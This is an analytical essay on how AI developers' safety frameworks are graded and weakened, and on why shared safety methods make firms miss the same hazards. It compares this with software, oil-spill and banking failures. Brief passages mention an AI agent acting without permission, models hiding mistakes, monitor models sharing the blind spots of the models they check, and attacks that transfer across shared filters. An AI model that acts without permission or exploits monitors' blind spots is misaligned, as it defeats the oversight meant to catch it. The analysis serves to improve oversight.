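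In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for this kind of result. They argued that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect, then protect their daily work from those structures by keeping goals vague and inspections light. A school might check every teacher's certificate, for instance, but rarely watch a lesson. This is called decoupling. An AI developer could do it by publishing a framework with all the expected headings while its engineers went on releasing models as before.

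Decoupling concerns what a company does, so weak documents don't prove it, although vague wording makes it easier. The innocent explanation for weak documents is that the science is young and companies don't yet know what to promise. This explains the low scores for analysis well, but it explains the low scores for governance much less well, since large companies have known how to run an internal audit for decades.

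### What the scores leave out

SaferAI's scores are based on companies' documents, so a company with careful engineers but a thin framework scores badly, while one that makes detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them. The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold that it had set far too high.

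Other graders rank the companies differently because they look at other evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit commitments. They note that AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

The benchmark is open to dispute. Companies score higher for stating the greatest risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm. Someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe might see such a number as false precision. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risk, and comparing companies' scores is more informative than looking at how far each one falls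 short of 100 percent.

The scores are also a baseline for 2025. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights. Apple joined them in 2024. The best study of whether companies kept these older promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

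The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they chose not to describe. Other scores were too high because companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on marking AI-generated content.

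The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the rest. All six had signed in the first round, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the gap, because Inflection also signed in the first round without being a member and scored only 37 percent. Inflection is an unusual case, though, because most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

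Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a model card, with a major release. It describes what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

xAI's case was more serious. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack abilities in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published that August, no longer contained them. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, but removing them after a model had passed them is what a sceptic would expect of a company that didn't intend to be bound.

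Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and a company that doesn't can be fined.

Outsiders still have few ways to check the claims in such reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

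### Two years of grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has had experts grade companies on both their promises and their conduct since 2024. The scale is one where 4.0 is an A. The table uses the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), and *AI Safety Index* (2026), the last of which covers evidence up to June 3.

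| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

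Among the six companies in all three editions, the lowest score was 0.65 in both 2024 (Meta) and 2026 (xAI). Over the same period, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.48 to 2.01. On this measure, the companies have become less alike, even though more of them now publish frameworks.

Small changes in these grades mean little because the panel's membership changed, its members weight the evidence as they see fit, and the list of indicators grew. Companies score higher on some indicators for agreeing with the institute's outlook, for example by endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. They also score higher if they answer the institute's questionnaire. xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026, so its grade may have fallen partly because it disclosed less rather than because it did less safety work.

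### Who caught up and who fell back

Meta is the clearest case of a laggard catching up. Its score has doubled since 2024, and its new framework is much fuller than the old one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments across versions of each company's framework and found that Meta had added 57, strengthened 13, and weakened or removed 11. The institute's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how attacks might happen, but criticized the company for not disclosing its thresholds or giving its board power over releases. Meta has therefore caught up only with the middle of the field.

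xAI caught up for a while and then slipped. It published a framework in 2025, but revised it that August so that many things it "would" do became things it "may" do. The February version promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August version said only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and that it may notify law enforcement. Zhu counted another 24 weakened or removed commitments in the June 2026 version, against 10 strengthened and 10 added. The company, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports is now called SpaceXAI, has published no account of what it changed in any revision.

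The leaders made most of their measured progress between the first edition of the index and December 2025, when OpenAI gained almost a full point. Their grades have hardly changed since then. The July edition came out before evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, so its grades don't reflect what is probably the largest advance by any leader in 2026.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading, since the clauses mostly let a company proceed when its rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) more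 cautiously reads the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

Google DeepMind strengthened some parts of its framework and weakened others in version 3.0, released in September 2025. It added manipulation and misalignment to the risks the framework covers, but made the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. The old threshold described substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the new one refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Zhu found that the next revision, version 3.1, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

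Some of the retreats are in testing. In a human uplift trial, researchers measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, according to METR. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no company that had run one for the flagship models it assessed. These trials are slow and expensive, and a model can be out of date before its trial ends, but they show more directly than a written test whether a model has crossed a biological threshold.

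### How much of the change was loosening

Across twelve revisions by seven companies, Zhu found 306 significant changes to existing commitments, of which 230, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so loosening accounts for just under half of all the changes. The counts don't measure whether the additions made up for the losses, since one firm promise to halt a release may matter more than ten promises to publish information.

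Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. 70 percent of the weakened commitments were not clearly identifiable from the company's own account of the revision, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.

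Zhu argues that this pattern fits decoupling, because a company that uses its framework to impress outsiders would advertise what it adds and say less about what it drops. The pattern could also arise innocently if the people who write the announcements are proudest of the new parts. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the direction of the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

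### Developers without a framework

Companies outside the leading American group have mostly not copied its practice of publishing safety frameworks. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and Mistral have still not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitment. Moonshot, whose best model is close to the frontier, has no framework either, and the institute doesn't grade it. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the 2026 index.

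Companies without a safety framework can still have some safety practices. Chinese law requires developers to label AI-generated content and report certain incidents, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute judged that this gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. Its 2026 reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models, and said it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. They also noted some safety research at Zhipu, but criticised the company's willingness to defer entirely to the government on the most extreme risks.

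Chinese developers may resemble each other because they answer to the same regulator, while American developers copied a format that Anthropic and METR invented. Western graders look for that format, so DeepSeek's score of 0.47 reflects both how little it does and how little it publishes in the expected form. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributes.

### Where the floor is now

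On paper, the minimum standard has risen among the eight large American developers, including Microsoft. None had a framework before September 2023, and by the end of 2025 the two lowest scorers, xAI and Nvidia, each scored 16 percent. California's law now makes it difficult for a large developer to go back to having no framework.

The evidence on conduct is much weaker and shows no clear rise. The lowest grade among the institute's original six companies is the same as in 2024. If the group includes every developer near the frontier, the minimum written standard has not risen, because at least one developer still has no framework.

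The wider minimum standard matters more than the American one for misuse, because an attacker can pick the least protected model that is capable enough. For accidents inside American companies' own systems, the American standard matters more.

A fixed minimum standard also protects less as models improve. Testing that was adequate for a model that could answer questions about hacking is not adequate for one that can break into networks by itself. Several developers near the frontier have not published a plan for either kind of model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment.

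## When firms that share methods miss the same dangers

A higher minimum standard protects people only from the hazards it covers, and every developer that uses a shared test will miss the hazards the test can't detect. How much this matters depends on how many developers have to miss a hazard before it does harm.

### Five developers and one hazard

Suppose five developers each look for a hazard in their own way, each misses it 30 percent of the time, and the misses are independent. At least one developer misses it 83 percent of the time (1 minus 0.7 to the fifth power), but all five miss it only 0.24 percent of the time (0.3 to the fifth power).

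Now suppose they all switch to one better method, which misses the hazard 10 percent of the time, for all of them at once.

| Disaster follows if | Separate methods | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer misses the hazard | 83% | 10% |
| At least three miss it | 16% | 10% |
| At least four miss it | 3.1% | 10% |
| All five miss it | 0.24% | 10% |

The shared method does much better than separate methods in the top row and much worse in the bottom one, where a single company that found the danger could have warned the rest. The cases in between matter because rivals may not believe a warning. A company that reports a danger its four competitors can't find may seem mistaken, or seem to be trying to slow them down. If the others act only once three companies have found the danger, separate methods fail 16 percent of the time and the shared method is better.

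Hirshleifer (1983) named the two extremes in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The worst contributor determines the level everyone gets of a weakest-link good, such as an industry's shared reputation, while the most successful contributor determines it for a best-shot good. Keeping dangerous open-weight models off the internet is a weakest-link problem, because one release is enough for an attacker. Discovering that a common training technique teaches models to hide their mistakes is closer to a best-shot problem, because one developer can find the flaw and tell everyone.

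Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. A company that skimps on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection too. With a best-shot good, any effort short of the best adds nothing, so each company has a reason to let another do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). Developers should therefore be more willing to match each other's safeguards than to search for hazards nobody has found yet.

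Researchers have found a similar conflict between private and public benefit in algorithmic monoculture, where many employers or lenders use the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

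Separate methods look so good in the table because it treats misses as independent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of hazards are so unexpected that every developer misses them whatever its method, while each developer still misses 30 percent overall. All five then miss the same hazard 5.1 percent of the time, about twenty times as often as if their misses were independent. If 10 percent of hazards are this unexpected, separate methods have no advantage over the shared one.

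Software engineers once relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, even in systems that could kill people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the assumption holds, two or three decent programs can together be extremely reliable. The Airbus A310's wing-flap control system used two separately written programs and disconnected itself if they disagreed.

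Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it entered the experiment.

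Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on one million random test cases. They checked the answers against another version that had already been through several million tests. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

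About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

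The experiment used small programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that other programs might behave differently. They concluded that separate versions are less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

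Researchers have since tried the same idea with programs written by AI systems. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs from various combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language. It found 429 cases of programs failing together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how much voting among programs improves reliability. Groups of five programs achieved 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given, while groups written by a single model achieved less than 30 percent, so using different models helped.

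AI developers' safety teams probably have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, since many of their members have worked together. Five such teams could each design a different test and all overlook the same hazard.

### Five spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico

Competing firms may not even work separately, as the students did. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Eight weeks later, a congressional subcommittee questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell and BP's American business about their plans for responding to such a spill. *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2010) is the official transcript.

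Each plan was more than 500 pages long. The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, said their content was "90 percent identical" and that even the cover photographs were the same. One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five. Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which according to Markey had not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three listed the same marine mammal expert as a contact, although he had died in 2005, four years before the companies filed at least some of the plans.

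The references to walruses were harmless, but they suggest that nobody at four large companies had read the plan closely. The instructions for an underwater blowout were a more serious weakness. If ordinary equipment couldn't stop the flow of oil, BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips all planned, in identical words, to "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". BP's plan also claimed that the company could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. By the time of the hearing, BP was capturing about 15,000 barrels a day from a spill of perhaps 40,000.

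The companies relied on the same spill contractor and the same stock of chemicals in Mississippi. Sharing equipment can be sensible, because five companies are unlikely to have large spills in the same week. But when BP's methods failed, no competitor had a better plan or different tools to lend. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), staff of the national commission on the spill found that BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which is slow, and that the government was equally unprepared to supervise.

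ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called the plans' mention of walruses an embarrassment but said regulation prescribed much of the plans' content, including the models for predicting where oil would spread. Chevron's John Watson also pointed to the regulator's guidelines. If they were right, the regulator helped make the five plans alike and then approved them all with the same mistakes.

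Markey said the companies' spending on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response averaged $20 million a year, less than 0.1% of their profits. Hirshleifer's theory would predict such low spending, because a better way to cap a well would have helped every company in the Gulf. A simpler explanation comes from Joe Barton, the full committee's senior Republican, who said everyone had come to believe that blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, would always work.

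### How banks came to sell together

The oil companies' plans failed for the same reason, but one company's plan didn't make another company's spill worse. Banks' risk models before the 2008 financial crisis were more dangerous in this respect, because a response that made one bank safer could harm the others.

Large banks measured their risk with a statistic called Value-at-Risk. A bank with a 99 percent Value-at-Risk of $4 billion estimates that it has a 1 percent chance of losing more than that over a given period. A cautious bank might hold at least $4 billion of equity, its owners' money, to absorb a loss of that size.

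Suppose a bank keeps enough equity to cover its Value-at-Risk, which is estimated by its model at 4 percent of its assets. With $4 billion of equity, it can hold $100 billion of assets. If markets become more volatile and the estimate doubles to 8 percent, the same equity supports only $50 billion, so the bank sells the other $50 billion. It could sell to its competitors if only its own estimate had risen, but if their models use similar data and methods, their estimates rise at about the same time and they want to sell too. Prices fall, which reduces every bank's equity and makes markets look even more volatile, so the banks have to sell more.

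Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, looked for this behaviour at eight of the largest American banks and securities firms. During the crisis, the firms' measured risk per dollar of assets rose by more than five standard deviations. Their leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of Value-at-Risk to equity barely changed, as one would expect if the firms were cutting their assets to keep Value-at-Risk in line with equity.

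The evidence is good but doesn't prove that the models caused the sales. Frightened lenders were demanding more collateral at the time, which would have forced a bank to shrink regardless of its model. Adrian and Shin's own explanation is that lenders impose the limit. Among the five investment banks, a 1 percent rise in measured risk went with a fall in leverage of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percent, while a strict Value-at-Risk rule would predict a fall of 1 percent.

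In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models suffered unprecedented losses. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated the returns of typical strategies to test whether funds with similar portfolios had all sold at once. They found signs that funds had begun selling such portfolios in July and continued until the end of the year.

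In *Rethinking the financial network* (April 2009), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued that "Finance became a monoculture". He partly blamed Basel II, the international rules on bank capital, because he thought this "prescriptive rule-book" encouraged banks to manage risk with similar models. He also pointed out that the returns of banks, insurers and hedge funds had an average correlation above 0.9 between 2004 and 2007, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. That figure is less striking than it looks because he used cumulative returns, and almost everything rose during the boom.

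Haldane and an ecologist later argued in an essay that when all banks do the same thing, each can minimise its own risk while maximising the chance that the whole system collapses. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets and make them more stable* quotes this argument. A supervisor who examined each bank separately could have approved them all and missed the risk to the system.

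AI developers don't yet have a close equivalent of this selling spiral. One could arise if many hospitals or power companies came to depend on a few models and the developers' shared safety rules required every developer to withdraw those models on the same day.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, so it matters whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, the average was 60 percent, while random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent. Across 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

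Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. This is a problem for oversight, because the models companies would most like to use as monitors are the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

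Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem by having one model mark the others' answers. The marking model scored weaker models too highly because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. They also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Part of that gap is reasonable, since good employers should agree about a badly qualified applicant, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has little chance of being judged differently by another employer.

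Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. If three equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, compared with 53 percent at a correlation of 0.2. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from other research and a real surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

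How much of this similarity is excessive depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of the excess can "virtually disappear" when researchers choose a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. For instance, some questions have a wrong answer that tempts almost everyone. If the baseline accounts for this, it is unremarkable for two models to choose that answer.

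The objection matters more for explaining shared errors than for safety. Knight and Leveson wrote that when their programs are in operation, it matters only that two of them fail on the same input, not why. The same is true for a developer that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. But the reason matters when the developer looks for a remedy. A model with different training may help if the models fail together because they learned from the same data, but it probably won't if they fail together because the problem is hard.

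Buying models from several companies does not reliably provide independent checks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure useful differences between models directly. They compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts, as one compresses a computer file. Two answers that share a lot of structure take up less space together. Models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest.

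Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models that would vote on each answer. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain took little effort, but most of the errors remained. The test covered questions with fixed answers, not agents that act over hours or days, which developers most need to monitor. Tieman and Markou cite the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents took part and refusals were rare, as a sign that a large group of similar agents can fail together.

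Attackers can exploit similarity too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which attacks designed for one model also worked on others, to the extent that the models shared structure. If all developers adopted the same filter, someone who got past it at one company could probably get past it at the rest. A better filter might still be worth sharing, but developers would have to be ready to repair it everywhere at once.

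### A few evaluators and a fixed list of dangers

A few organisations shape how several developers look for danger. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, assessed the risks from internal agents at four companies in early 2026, and wrote example safety policies for others. If METR overlooks a kind of misbehaviour, several companies may overlook it too. Shared tests carry the same risk. If the Virology Capabilities Test omits a skill an attacker would need, every developer that relies on it will misjudge its models in the same direction.

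An evaluator with several clients also has an advantage over five separate ones, because it can recognise a pattern that looks like a fluke at any single company. The aviation industry found out why pilots were ignoring a ground-proximity alarm by pooling reports from many airlines. AI developers can therefore use more evaluators and still benefit from sharing them. OpenAI's arrangement includes METR and three other assessors, which gives it some of the benefits of both approaches.

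Choosing different evaluators helps less if they all look for the same things. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks barely address unknown risks. They note that the documents concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company can test those categories thoroughly without looking outside them. The oil companies likewise had detailed figures for how many barrels they could collect, but no tested way to cap a deep well quickly.

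Other industries discovered many of their hazards through accidents and then changed their practices. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. They also found that companies' plans for loss of control mostly describe research the companies hope to do, not measures they could use now. A developer that discovered such a problem in its model would find few ready measures to copy from a rival.

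### Remedies that keep some variety

Developers can use both a shared test and their own methods. Suppose five developers all run a shared test that misses a hazard 10 percent of the time, and each adds its own method, which misses it 30 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, at least one developer misses the hazard 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under the shared test alone. All five miss it 0.024 percent of the time. On both measures, the combination does better than either approach alone. The real benefit would be smaller, because hazards that escape a good shared test are likely to be harder for other methods to detect.

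A common minimum that leaves companies free to choose their methods would work similarly. A regulator could plant known flaws in a model and require each developer's tests to find, say, 90 percent of them, without prescribing the tests. This avoids part of the problem with Basel II and the spill plans, where official rules pushed companies towards the same models. But somebody has to think of a flaw to plant it, so a company could pass and still miss hazards nobody has imagined.

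Companies could also choose evaluators by how differently they fail, as Tieman and Markou did with models. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model and a second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if the teams work independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That implies a total of about 30, and the teams have found 25 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But if the teams share a blind spot, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, so a nearly complete overlap may mean that they looked in the same places rather than that they were thorough.

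To find unknown hazards, Stelling and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers have no list of harms to look for and try to make a model do harm. A tester might give an agent an ordinary job for a week and study whatever goes wrong. The testers should include people from outside AI, since the students' experiment suggests that people with similar training get stuck in similar places.

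By Hirshleifer's logic, companies will spend too little on this search if each must pay for its own, because all of them benefit from any discovery. A joint fund or a government could pay several outside teams to search in different ways and require them to report to every developer. Rewards for discoveries would also help, particularly if a new kind of hazard earned more than another example of a familiar one.

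Knight and Leveson doubted that chance would produce enough variety. They noted that hardware engineers study how supposedly separate parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent it. Developers could do the same by listing the data, tools, staff and assumptions that their safety tests share. If all five rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its plans, for example, at least one should develop a method that works without it.

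### What variety costs

Building five separate tests costs more than building one of the same quality. If developers have $50 million between them, they can spend it all on one test or $10 million on each of five, but the five may be much worse. Specialists are harder to divide than money, so an industry that employs only a few virologists with experience of dangerous pathogens may do better to put them on the same team.

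If companies are free to choose their own methods, a careless one can pick an easy test, announce that its model passed, and describe the choice as a contribution to diversity of methods. Outsiders can compare scores on a shared test much more easily than they can judge five private ones. Using more evaluators also gives more people access to confidential models, which creates more opportunities for theft.

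For a well-understood hazard with a good test, such as theft of model weights through a familiar weakness, these costs will often outweigh the benefits of variety. Knight and Leveson expected that few software projects could afford complete duplication, and suggested reserving it for the functions that could do the most damage. For AI developers, those would include the checks that determine whether a model can act unsupervised, because a mistake there could disable the other safeguards.
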